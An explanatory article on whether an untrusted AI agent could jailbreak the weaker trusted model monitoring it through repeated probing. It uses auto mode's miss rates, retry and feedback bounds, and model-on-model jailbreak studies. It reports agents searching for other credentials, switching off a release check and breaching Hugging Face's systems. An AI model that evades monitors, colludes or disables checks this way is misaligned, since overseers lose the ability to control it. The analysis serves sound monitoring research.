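# Could an untrusted AI jailbreak the trusted model monitoring it through repeated probing?

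## The arrangement and what repeated probing would require

AI monitoring means watching an AI system as it works so that people or software can step in before it causes harm. The system may make an honest mistake, follow hostile instructions it found in a document, or pursue an aim its developers never gave it. Developers need a way to catch all of these because they cannot yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended, as Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026).

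Language models increasingly serve as agents that run commands, edit files and use the web over long tasks. According to Taylor and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, it is now common to have a second language model review an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both.

In this arrangement, a capable but untrusted model does the work, and a weaker but trusted model judges its actions. Researchers call the first model the policy and the second the monitor. A model is trusted if its developers judge it unlikely to work against them on purpose, and untrusted if nobody has shown this. The monitor's answer on a single action, such as "allow" or "alarm", is called its verdict.

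Repeated probing means making many attempts to mislead the monitor and using the results of earlier ones to choose the next. The policy could get better at this with practice. To guard against that, a developer might clear the monitor's memory between actions, rotate several monitors, or hide the verdicts from the policy. Whether these measures would help depends on how the monitor fails and what the policy can learn from its own failures.

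### A coding agent and its reviewer

Claude Code is a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. It originally asked the user's permission before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and over time stopped paying close attention to what they were approving. On 24 March 2026 (Willison, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026), Anthropic launched an alternative called auto mode, in which a second model decides in the user's place.

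The agent can read files and edit inside the project folder without review. Riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the monitor, which first gives a quick yes or no under instructions to lean towards blocking. If this first pass flags the action, the monitor reasons about it at length and decides whether to allow it. When an action is blocked, the agent receives a reason and can try another way. Auto mode has since become the default for interactive terminal sessions. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, the default monitor is Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model than the Opus and Fable models that can do the coding.

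A monitor's miss rate is the share of bad actions it passes, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it flags. On 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, Anthropic measured a false-alarm rate of 0.4% for the full process. The full process also missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. Because that sample is small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The quick first pass alone missed only 6.6% of the same cases but flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, so Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for far fewer interruptions.

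Developers use a weaker model to monitor the strongest one mainly because the strongest model is the one they are unsure they can trust. A second copy of it would raise the same doubt, whereas a weaker model is less able to plan a deception, and its developers have usually had longer to study it. A weaker model is also cheaper to run, which matters because the monitor has to check action after action. And judging an action often takes less skill than performing one. For example, it is easier to notice that a command deletes a database than to build a database.

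The realistic alternative to a monitoring model is often a tired human. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes research suggesting that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions than manual approval. This evidence is only suggestive, because the sessions, from May and June 2026, had already been flagged by the company's safety pipeline and were graded by a model.

The monitor is not always much less capable than the policy. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one frontier agent to monitor another. The monitor also does not always work alone. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the layered system the company uses on its own agents. Probes of the agent's internal activations come first, followed by a model-based reviewer, and then an investigative agent and human responders.

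A trusted monitor can still be easy to fool, however the developer picks it. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) lists two separate claims that a developer should have to support: that the monitors would detect a rogue agent, and that the monitors are trusted. The first is about skill and the second about loyalty. Auto mode's misses illustrate the difference, since Anthropic traces most of those it examined to errors of judgement. The monitor usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it.

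The judgement that the trusted model is loyal may be wrong. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities by AI scientists from many countries, names the unverified alignment of AI overseers as a core gap.

### Three ways a monitor can fail

A harmful action can get past the monitor for quite different reasons, but each time the log records only an "allow" next to an action that should have raised an alarm.

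A single input may mislead the monitor, even if the attacker has never interacted with it before. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to act against its rules, which for a monitor are its instructions on what to flag. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, attackers consistently develop new jailbreaks against the most advanced models, and one public effort gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks. Researchers say a jailbreak transfers if it also works on a different model.

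Gradual persuasion happens over many messages. Explanations accumulate, or a run of approved actions makes the next one look normal, until the monitor accepts what it would have refused at the start. This works only on a monitor that sees or remembers earlier exchanges. A stateless monitor, which judges each action with no memory of earlier ones, is not exposed to it, although one long submission can still contain a whole argument. Anthropic removed the agent's own prose from what its auto mode monitor reads, so that the agent "can't talk the classifier into making a bad call". That monitor is still not stateless, because it rereads the user's messages and the agent's past actions at each check. Without anyone persuading it, it sometimes missed a bad action because it treated an earlier approval of a similar action as consent to the new one.

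A monitor may also recognise the danger and let the action pass anyway. Collusion means that the policy and the monitor act in each other's favour against their instructions. They don't have to communicate to do this, since two models from the same training might independently reach the same conclusion about what to let through. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* lists undesirable collusion among the risks of multi-agent systems. Choosing a trusted monitor is supposed to rule out collusion, so the missing verification matters.

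Which remedy could work depends on why the monitor failed. Clearing the monitor's memory undoes gradual persuasion, but it doesn't stop an input that works the first time the monitor sees it. Rotating monitors helps against a jailbreak only to the extent that the jailbreak doesn't transfer between them. Neither measure does much about collusion if every monitor in the rotation is inclined to favour the policy.

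### Four conditions for repeated probing

A policy can get better at misleading its monitor through practice only if four conditions hold at once. The monitor must have a weakness, the policy must receive some feedback, something must carry lessons from one attempt to the next, and the people or software in charge must let the policy continue after failed attempts. The evidence from theory, experiments and deployed systems usually addresses only some of these conditions.

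The easiest condition to grant is that the monitor has a weakness. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* describes monitors as "imperfect and vulnerable to adversarial attacks". A miss rate measured on ordinary traffic probably understates the problem, because nobody chose the actions in that traffic to get past the monitor. An untrusted AI that searches for a weakness needs to find only one kind of action that the monitor reliably misjudges. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, monitoring safeguards are imperfect, especially under attacks optimised to make them fail.

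Studies of such attacks usually report an attack success rate, the share of test items on which an attack worked at least once within the allowed tries. The rate depends on the number of tries, because even a small chance of success per try adds up. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. The success rates that developers reported for prompt injection within ten tries fell for models released between May 2024 and August 2025 but remained relatively high.

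Feedback is whatever the policy learns about the monitor's verdict, either directly or from what happens next. Auto mode gives a blocked agent a reason, which in most sessions, according to Anthropic, names the rule it broke. The reason is meant to help the agent find a safer route, so that a false alarm leads to one retry instead of ending the session. Even without a reason, the agent can see whether its command ran, so a monitor that blocks actions always reveals its verdict. A monitor that lets the action proceed and alerts somebody else can keep its verdict hidden from the agent, but the harm may occur before anyone responds.

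What the policy learns from one attempt must also carry over to the next. Within a session, the policy's context (the text it is working from) holds the record of what the monitor blocked. Across sessions, lessons could carry over through notes in a file, messages to other copies of the model, or training. Training can do this without any plan by the policy. If developers reward a model according to a monitor's scores, training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, including behaviour that merely escapes notice. Both the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and the *Singapore Consensus 2026* warn that optimising a system on its monitor's output can make the monitoring less reliable. None of these ways of retaining lessons depends on the monitor's memory, so clearing that memory would not remove what the policy has learned.

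Developers choose how many blocked actions a system tolerates. Auto mode hands control to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. When no user was present, Anthropic at first ended the process at that point. According to its current permission modes documentation, the blocked action fails and the agent keeps working. The limit therefore restricts the agent much less in unattended runs than it used to.

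A developer who treated every block as an attack would mostly shut down innocent work. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent doing nothing wrong would be blocked twenty times in about 5,000 reviewed actions. According to Anthropic's guidance, repeated blocks usually mean the monitor lacks context about the user's systems. The surrounding software, not the monitor, counts blocks, so a system can keep a record of failed attempts even if its monitor is stateless.

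Repeated probing helps the untrusted model only if all four conditions hold. Even if one fails, a first attempt can still succeed, either by luck or because an input that worked against another model also works on the monitor.

### Ability and inclination

Whether an untrusted model could mislead its monitor is a separate question from whether it would try. In most experiments where one model attacks another, researchers instruct it to attack. Success then shows that the model can do it, but not how often it would do so unasked, and failure may only mean that the researchers did not elicit the model's full ability.

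Direct tests of the arrangement show that a model can mislead the monitor watching it. UK AISI found that recent models got past a monitor more often than earlier ones, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account. The argument that follows rests mainly on wider research into models that jailbreak, persuade, exploit or favour other models, and into how other fields handle an adversary who keeps trying. That research can show whether each condition is realistic, but not how often a particular policy would succeed against a particular monitor.

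Evidence about what AI agents are inclined to do comes largely from incidents. When Anthropic described the design of auto mode, it wrote that it did not see agents pursuing their own goals in practice. Later, in the summer of 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached Hugging Face's systems. An expert panel established by the UN General Assembly examined the case and concluded, in the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal their actions. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control.

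Opinion on oversight has shifted over the same months. In May 2026, UK AISI judged that existing techniques largely worked well for current systems, but identified more than twenty ways they could degrade. By December, Taylor and colleagues reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Repeated probing may not require a hostile aim. Anthropic describes one agent that met a login error partway through a task and began searching for other credentials, and another that failed a check before a software release and retried with the check switched off. Both were trying to finish what the user had asked for, and both treated a safeguard as an obstacle. An agent could treat a monitor's block the same way. Anthropic sends each denial with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block, but a persistent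 agent that ignores this instruction could end up testing its monitor repeatedly without intending to deceive anyone.

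## What theory says about repeated tries and verdicts

An agent that keeps testing its monitor is more likely to get past it than the miss rate on a single action suggests. How quickly that probability grows depends mainly on what happens after an alarm and how much the agent learns from each verdict. Elementary probability covers the effect of alarms. The closest theory on learning from verdicts comes from statistics, where researchers have worked out how quickly repeated questions about a hidden dataset reveal its contents.

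### Independent attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened before, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.02, the chance of at least one success is 2% for a single attempt, about 50% for 35 attempts, and 87% for 100 attempts.

The chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. A better monitor slows this decay only in proportion to how much it lowers p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If p falls from 0.02 to 0.002, the policy needs about 350 attempts instead of 35 for an even chance of success, and software can retry quickly.

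The formula assumes that failed attempts carry no penalty, that every attempt has the same chance of success, and that the policy learns nothing from earlier attempts. Dropping either of the first two assumptions usually helps the developer, while dropping the third helps the policy.

### The race between success and alarm

In most monitoring arrangements a failed attempt can raise an alarm, and enough alarms end the run. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability s, raises an alarm with probability a, and otherwise changes nothing, as when the monitor allows an action that turns out to achieve nothing harmful. The uneventful attempts only delay the outcome. Success comes before the first alarm with probability

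r = s + (1 − s − a)s + (1 − s − a)²s + … = s / (s + a),

where the terms are the chances of succeeding on the first attempt, on the second after one uneventful attempt, and so on. With s = 0.02 and a = 0.5, r is about 4%.

If the developer tolerates several alarms, the policy effectively starts over after each one. It succeeds before the m-th alarm with probability 1 − (1 − r)^m, where r is the probability that it succeeds before the first. This is about 11% for m = 3 and 32% for m = 10. By comparison, a hundred attempts with the same 2% chance per attempt and no penalty gave 87%.

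The formula no longer contains the number of attempts, so the policy gains nothing just by trying more times. r depends only on the ratio of successes to alarms. If the policy found attempts that succeeded just as rarely but set off an alarm 2% of the time instead of 50%, r would rise from 4% to one half. A low miss rate is therefore not enough if the monitor raises no alarm on most of the failed attempts.

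When every attempt is an openly harmful action, the monitor either passes it or flags it, so s + a = 1 and r is the miss rate. At auto mode's miss rate of 17%, if attempts were independent, an agent would have a 43% chance of getting a harmful action through before the third block and a 98% chance before the twentieth. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because the 17% comes from 52 different actions rather than repeated attempts at the same one.

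A strict limit also stops well-behaved agents. At auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4%, halting at the first alarm would interrupt such an agent about once in every 250 reviewed actions. Fewer false alarms would improve security as well as convenience, because the developer could set a stricter limit without causing more interruptions.

### Why attempts on one monitor are not independent

If a monitor always gives the same answer to the same input, resending an input that failed will not work. It is uncertain which inputs work, and each failure is evidence that similar inputs will fail too. As an extreme case, suppose that 2% of monitors always fall for a certain input and the other 98% never do. A policy that tries this input on an unknown monitor has a 2% chance of succeeding on the first attempt, and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is still 2%.

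Experiments on jailbreaks show a milder version of this. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) repeatedly sent 159 harmful requests to AI models. Resending an unchanged request 500 times gained almost nothing when the randomness in the models' answers was switched off. Resending helped somewhat with randomness on, but random variations of the request then succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as plain resending on three leading models of the time. An input that had worked once worked again only about 20% of the time.

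Whether an attempt works depends partly on the goal, partly on the exact wording and partly on luck in the model's sampling. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) models these factors separately and finds that repeating the same wording helps only up to a point. A developer can remove the luck by making the monitor's verdicts deterministic, so that repeating an identical attempt no longer helps, but the policy can still vary its attempts.

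### From exponential curves to power laws

Some harmful requests are much harder to get past a model than others, which slows the growth of the overall success rate. In the experiments by Hughes and colleagues, 100 random variations per request broke Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 41% of the requests, and 10,000 variations broke it on 78%. If all the requests had been equally hard, the rate would have passed 99% by 1,000 tries. The researchers fitted a power law, −log(success rate) = a·N^(−b), where N is the number of tries and a and b are constants for each model. Under this law, once success is common, each tenfold increase in tries cuts the share of unbroken requests by a roughly constant factor. Using the first 1,000 tries, they predicted the success rate after 10,000 text attempts to within 4.4 percentage points on average.

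This looked odd, because the elementary formula predicts exponential decay. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found that each individual request followed the exponential curve, and that the power law appeared only in the average across requests.

Suppose each request has its own chance p of being broken on each try, and these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of requests still unbroken after k tries is the average of (1 − p)^k over all values of p, which is 1/(k + 1). That leaves 10% unbroken after nine tries and 1% after 99. If every request had a chance of one half, only 0.2% would be left after nine tries. The decline is slower when the chances vary because the easy requests tend to be broken early, so those that remain are increasingly the hard ones.

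Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the share of requests still unbroken after k tries falls like k^(−b) if the density of requests with success chance p scales like p^(b − 1) as p approaches zero. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. This rule also explains an exception in the earlier data. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, was jailbroken on every request within the allowed tries, so it had no group of very hard requests, and its unbroken share fell faster than any power law.

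Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, later forecast risk by modeling the spread of difficulty with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Applying the elementary formula to each request separately missed by 12.04 points. The formula gives a request that failed on all 100 tries zero chance of ever succeeding, but a request with a true 1% chance per try fails on all 100 tries 37% of the time.

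The exact shape of the curve is still disputed. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports that a large share of requests never succeeded in 100 tries, and its fit required a separate group of requests with no chance of success. Biroli ran up to 10,000 tries on 400 requests and found no fixed power law. The exponent rose from about 0.1 at two tries to above 2 after several hundred. The curve became exponential at the very end, but only because the hardest request in a finite test set eventually determines the curve's shape.

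These two findings conflict less than they seem to, because 100 tries cannot distinguish a zero chance of success from a very small one. The results also depend on who judges success. Under the stricter of Biroli's automated judges, up to 43 of the 400 requests never succeeded. The lenient judge recorded many more successes, but people who checked a sample of these from one model considered only 14% harmful. Biroli's models were also small, with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

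If a policy needs one particular action to pass the monitor, its chances follow the curve for that action, which may be close to flat, rather than the average curve. If many different harmful actions would serve its purpose, its chances depend mainly on the ones that pass most easily, and most of the danger comes in the first few attempts. Which attack is more dangerous can also change with the number of tries. Feng and colleagues tested two attacks on the same model, and the one that was weaker on the first try had overtaken the other by the fifteenth. A developer who tests a monitor with one attempt per action could therefore prepare for the wrong attack.

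### What the policy can learn from verdicts

The attempts discussed so far took no account of earlier results, but repeated probing does. The theory of adaptive data analysis covers this case. It concerns an analyst who asks a series of questions about the same data, choosing each one based on the earlier answers.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated the danger with 10,000 examples whose labels were random, so no method could truly predict them with more than 50% accuracy. Another 10,000 examples were set aside as a check. A simulated analyst used the check data to decide which of 10,000 meaningless variables to keep, then built a predictor from 500 of them. On the same check data, the predictor appeared to be more than 63% accurate. This required no intent to cheat, because the analyst's choices had adapted to chance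 patterns in the check data.

A monitor's weaknesses resemble those accidents because they are specific to that monitor, the policy cannot see them directly, and each verdict reveals a little about them. The theory assumes nothing about the analyst's goals or skill, so its guarantees also hold against an adversary.

The most useful of these guarantees has a short derivation. Suppose the developer draws a monitor at random from a large set, and any attempt chosen in advance beats the drawn monitor with probability at most β. The policy may ask the monitor k yes-or-no questions before making its attempt. Once the policy's method is fixed, its attempt depends only on the answers. There are 2^k possible series of answers, so there are at most 2^k possible attempts. The list of possible attempts doesn't depend on which monitor the developer draws, so each attempt on it works with probability at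 most β. The chance that at least one works is no more than the sum of their separate chances, so the policy succeeds with probability at most 2^k·β. If the policy makes random choices, the same argument applies to each way those choices could turn out.

Dwork and colleagues call this a description-length bound, because k bits can describe everything the policy has learned. With β at one in a million, ten answers raise the bound to about 0.001. Twenty raise it above 1, so it no longer guarantees anything.

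The bound is much tighter if the system stops at the first alarm. The k verdicts must then be all "allow", or zero or more "allow" verdicts followed by an alarm. That leaves k + 1 possible records instead of 2^k, so even 1,000 queries give a bound of only about 0.001. A verdict gives the policy information only if it could have gone either way, and under this rule an alarm ends the run.

Dwork and colleagues extend the count to systems that stop at a later alarm. The table uses their count, with β set to one in a million.

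| Queries | Stop at 1st alarm | Stop at 2nd alarm | Stop at 3rd alarm | Never stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.00002 | 0.0002 | 0.001 | no guarantee |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.17 | no guarantee |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.50 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

Over long tasks, each additional alarm a developer tolerates greatly weakens the guarantee. But the strictest rule, which allows none, is hard to use at current false-alarm rates. At a rate of 0.4%, a harmless agent would set off about four alarms in 1,000 actions and would have only a 2% chance of setting off none. A developer who let an agent continue after four alarms would have no guarantee left.

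How close a policy can come to the bound depends on what the answers reveal. Suppose a monitor's only weakness is a secret number between one and a million. If each answer showed whether the number was higher or lower than the policy's guess, the policy could find it with twenty answers, as the bound allows. But it would have only a one in a thousand chance of finding the number in a thousand guesses if each answer showed only whether the guess was right. The formula for independent attempts gives almost the same figure.

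Explanations reveal much more than bare verdicts. Suppose that a monitor either allows an action or names which of fifteen rules it broke. Each of the sixteen possible replies carries as much information as four yes-or-no answers, so five replies use up the guarantee. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a language model searching for faster software configurations. The test system returned precise speed measurements for three configurations in each of ten rounds, a total of 1,920 bits. The resulting margin of error was almost fifteen times the whole range of possible scores, so the theory gave no guarantee about the selected result. That margin depended only on how much information the feedback could carry, not on the model's strategy or intentions. The search system therefore made its final check on data that had not existed while the search was running.

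### Answering many queries while revealing little

A developer cannot withhold all feedback, because an honest agent needs some to do its work. Statisticians faced the same difficulty, since analysts need to check their ideas against real data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) note in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that exact answers let an analyst reconstruct nearly all of a data set using a number of questions proportional to its size. Adding a little random noise to each answer raises the safe number of questions from roughly n, the number of hidden examples, to roughly n². The noise hides quirks of the particular data set but leaves the broad patterns visible.

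The reusable holdout goes further by mostly giving analysts information they already have. Dwork and colleagues keep one part of the data hidden and let the analyst work freely with the rest. When the analyst submits a result, their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares its value on the two parts. If the values roughly agree, the analyst gets back the figure from the visible data and learns only that the result held up. If they disagree, the analyst gets a noisy version of the hidden figure, and the algorithm deducts one unit from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. The number of safe questions can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden data, as long as few of them draw on the budget. When the researchers repeated their experiment on random labels with Thresholdout, the false 63% disappeared.

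Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a similar method for machine-learning competitions, in which teams repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The Ladder releases a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so if each release must improve on the last by 0.01, a team can get at most about a hundred releases, however many submissions it makes. As with a limit on alarms, this keeps the number of possible histories small. In the worst case, the error of an ordinary leaderboard grows with the square root of the number of submissions, whereas the Ladder's grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of that number. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the first error by ten and the second by about 1.3.

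Blum and Hardt also attacked both kinds of leaderboard. They submitted random guesses, then combined the ones that scored well by luck into a final entry. The ordinary leaderboard gave this worthless entry better scores the more guesses they had made, while the Ladder's error stayed small. On 1,785 real submissions from 200 teams, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the original leaderboard, so honest competitors would have lost very little.

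AI agents also seem to make progress with little feedback. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), research agents that were told only whether a model had improved did about as well on all eight data sets as agents that saw full scores. This suggests a developer could cut down explanations without hurting honest work much. It also means an agent can make good progress from one bit of feedback at a time, and presumably so could an agent looking for a way past its monitor.

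Some developers already limit feedback in this way. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system in which agents improve other agents. The system hides a set of test cases from them and extracts only the overall pass rate. In its largest trial, performance rose by 11.1 percentage points on the visible cases and 10.5 on the 19 hidden ones, which suggests that the agents had learned something general. With only four to eight hidden cases, one case shifts the result by 12 to 25 points, so the check can detect little more than gross failure.

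These methods carry over to monitoring only in part. A leaderboard can harmlessly repeat an old score, but a monitor that stands between an agent and its next command must allow or block that command now. A noisy verdict would sometimes let a harmful action through or stop a harmless one. But according to *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (2026), with n examples, broad classes of methods that use no randomness of their own fail after roughly n questions, and reaching n² takes a substantial amount of randomness. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) relies on an earlier proof that n examples can support at most on the order of n² adaptive questions if the answers must have a fixed accuracy. The Ladder and Thresholdout get around this limit only by giving no fresh answer to most questions.

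The lessons that carry over most easily for a monitor are to say less in each reply and to reply less often. In the theory, questions that the analyst fixes in advance require little extra data, while rounds in which it revises its questions after seeing answers require much more. Dwork and colleagues give a method whose data requirement grows in proportion to the number of such rounds but only logarithmically with the number of questions. A monitor that reviews finished work in batches gives the policy fewer chances to adapt than one that answers after every command, but it also detects harm later.

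### Where the guarantees stop

These guarantees are all upper limits on the policy's chance of success. A limit of 1 guarantees the developer nothing, but it doesn't mean an attack would work, because the policy might still have no practical way to use twenty answers to produce a successful attempt.

The guarantees also need a small β to begin with, so limiting feedback can preserve a strong monitor's protection but does not make up for a weak monitor. A β of one in a million is far better than anything developers have measured for monitors. If a blind attempt works 2% of the time, as in the race between success and alarm, the 2^k bound exceeds 100% after six answers and no longer guarantees anything.

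The count of verdicts must also include those received by everyone who shares what they learn. The basic version of the Ladder assumes that each competitor has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of hidden data the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Many copies of one AI model can work under the same monitor, and if they exchange notes, the developer has to add up the verdicts they all receive. Separate limits on each session would miss most of that total. Software that records all the copies' queries together could enforce a shared limit.

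The most demanding assumption is that the policy starts with no information about the particular monitor. The proof requires the list of possible attempts to be fixed before the developer draws the monitor. If the policy already has information about which monitor it faces and how that monitor behaves, the list can include an attempt tailored to it, and β may be close to 1 before the first query. Developers often use a publicly available model as the monitor and keep it in service for months, which is far from a fresh random draw.

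A policy could also practise on a similar model elsewhere. This would raise no alarms and leave no queries on the deployed system's record, so neither a limit on alarms nor a count of verdicts would reflect what the policy had learned. Protection would then depend on how often inputs that fool the practice model also fool the real monitor, which cannot be derived from the mathematics of feedback.

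## Experiments in which one model jailbreaks another

Calculations about repeated tries assume a chance of success on each try. Experiments in which one language model attacks another show what that chance can be in practice and how it depends on the two models. In two large studies, researchers instructed one model, the attacker, to get another model, the target, to write harmful text that its developers had trained it to refuse. An untrusted model attacking its monitor would instead need a verdict of "allow", so the results apply only in part.

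### Ten-message conversations

*Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) tested four attacker models against nine target models. The attackers were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The targets included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and several open models. The researchers gave the attacker one of 70 harmful requests at a time, drawn from seven categories such as cybercrime and weapons, with general guidance on how to pursue it. The attacker then exchanged ten messages with the target without further human help. The target saw the whole conversation but not the attacker's private reasoning.

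Three language models scored every reply from 0 to 5 for harmfulness. The researchers reserved the top score for instructions detailed enough for a layperson to follow, and they counted a reply as a jailbreak only if it reached that score. The models' exact scores often differed, but their average closely matched the researchers' scores on a sample of 100 replies.

The headline success rate is 97.14%, or 68 of the 70 requests. A request counted as a success if any attacker got a top-scoring reply from any target at any point. With 36 pairings and ten replies in each, every request had 360 chances. Single replies reached the top score much less often, from 2.31% of the time for requests about drugs to 7.89% for cybercrime. If each reply independently had even a 2.31% chance of reaching the top score, all 360 would fall short for only about one request in 4,500. The high headline rate is therefore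 unsurprising, and the two requests that never got a top-scoring reply must have been harder than the rest.

A policy usually faces one monitor, so the results for each target are more informative. DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring reply to 90% of the requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash to 71%, GPT-4o to 61%, o4-mini to 34% and Llama 3.1 70B to 33%. Claude 4 Sonnet did so for only two requests, or 2.86%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8% to 9.8% (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025, preprint). These figures combine all four attackers, so each target had forty chances to fail on each request.

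The attackers differed almost as much. In the table, a request counts as broken if the attacker got a top-scoring reply from at least one of the nine targets.

| Attacker | Requests broken | Messages that the targets refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 20% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 13% |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% | 32% |

To test whether the conversations made the difference, the researchers also sent the 70 requests directly to the targets. Hardly any of the replies were harmful. DeepSeek-V3 gave the most replies with the top harm score, and it gave only three. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the attackers' effect, because each target received each direct request once but forty messages from attackers on the same subject.

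A second control matched the number of messages better. DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, played the attacker with the same instructions on a random subset of the requests. Only 4 of the 900 replies it received reached the top score. Reasoning seems to help an attacker, although one non-reasoning model is weak evidence. Reasoning alone also did not make Qwen3 235B an effective attacker. It often revealed its plan to the target or confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

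Human guidance also mattered. The attackers worked without supervision, but the approaches they used mostly came from their full instructions, and attackers given only a brief order to jailbreak the target did not appear able to succeed. A policy without such help would have to work out its own approach. The experiment does not show whether the models of 2025 could have done that, and it shows even less about their successors.

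### How success depends on the capability gap

Developers often choose a monitor that is weaker than the policy, so it matters how much a difference in ability helps the attacker. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) measured this on more than 600 pairs of models. The researchers used 22 open models as attackers and tested 29 targets, including commercial models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each attacker had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests. A model not used in the attacks judged every reply afterwards, and a request counted as broken if any try succeeded. The researchers ran up to four published attack methods on each pair and kept the result of the most successful one.

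They measured ability by MMLU-Pro, a demanding multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score. Some of that trend may reflect basic competence, because attempts that didn't follow the attack's required format counted as failures. Success correlated most strongly with scores on the social-science parts of the exam, so the researchers suggested that good attackers rely on psychological insight and persuasiveness. The correlation is only weak evidence for this, because a model that does well on one part of the exam usually does well on the others.

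For any one target, success followed an S-shaped curve in the difference between the two models' abilities. To compute this difference, the researchers first convert each exam score p, a number between 0 and 1, into its logit, log(p / (1 − p)). The logit is 0 for a score of one half and grows without limit as the score approaches 1. The capability gap is then

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score).

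Logits give more weight to differences near the top of the scale. A rise from 0.89 to 0.99, which removes most of a model's remaining errors, is worth more than four times as much as a rise from 0.20 to 0.30. The fitted curve is

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^−(kδ + c)),

where k determines how strongly success responds to the gap and c fixes the success rate between equally capable models. For a typical target, Panfilov and colleagues use k = 1.5 and c = 0.7. (Their paper prints the second number as −0.7 because its formula subtracts it.)

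If the attacker scores 0.60 and the target 0.40, their logits are 0.41 and −0.41, so the gap δ is 0.81. Then kδ + c is 1.5 × 0.81 + 0.7 = 1.92, and the predicted success rate is 87%. The table gives this and four other cases.

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Capability gap | Predicted success within 25 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 67% |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 87% |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.81 | 37% |
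| 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.10 | 91% |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | −1.10 | 28% |

An attacker model succeeds on about two thirds of requests against a typical target of equal strength, and on a substantial share even when it is moderately weaker than the target. A trusted monitor that is weaker than the policy it monitors would be easier to jailbreak than one of equal strength.

The last two rows of the table are extrapolations, because the strongest attacker in the study scored only about 0.62. They also depend on how one defines the gap. The researchers tried four definitions, and the logarithm of the ratio of the two scores fitted the data slightly better than the difference in logits. They kept the difference in logits because they expected it to work better for future models near the top of the scale. Measured by the ratio, the gap between scores of 0.90 and 0.75 is only as large as the gap between 0.36 and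 0.30. The existing data don't show which definition will hold for stronger models.

The curve also fitted some of the most capable targets poorly, explaining only about 30% of the variation in success rates for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with around 80% for several of the Qwen2.5 models. The trend also doesn't prove that ability itself protects a target. Newer models tend to be more capable and may also have received more safety training, but the researchers had no public measure of how much safety training each developer had done. Greater ability can also create a new weakness. Fortune (2025) reported on an attack that exploits a model's step-by-step reasoning and, in some tests, fooled major commercial models more than 80% of the time.

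Panfilov and colleagues also used the curve to predict how often human attacks will work. They treated a human tester as a model with a score of 0.898 and predicted that human attacks will work less and less often as models surpass that score. If they are right, a developer who relies on human testers could find few weaknesses in a capable monitor while a more capable policy could still find many.

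### Targets that resisted stronger attackers

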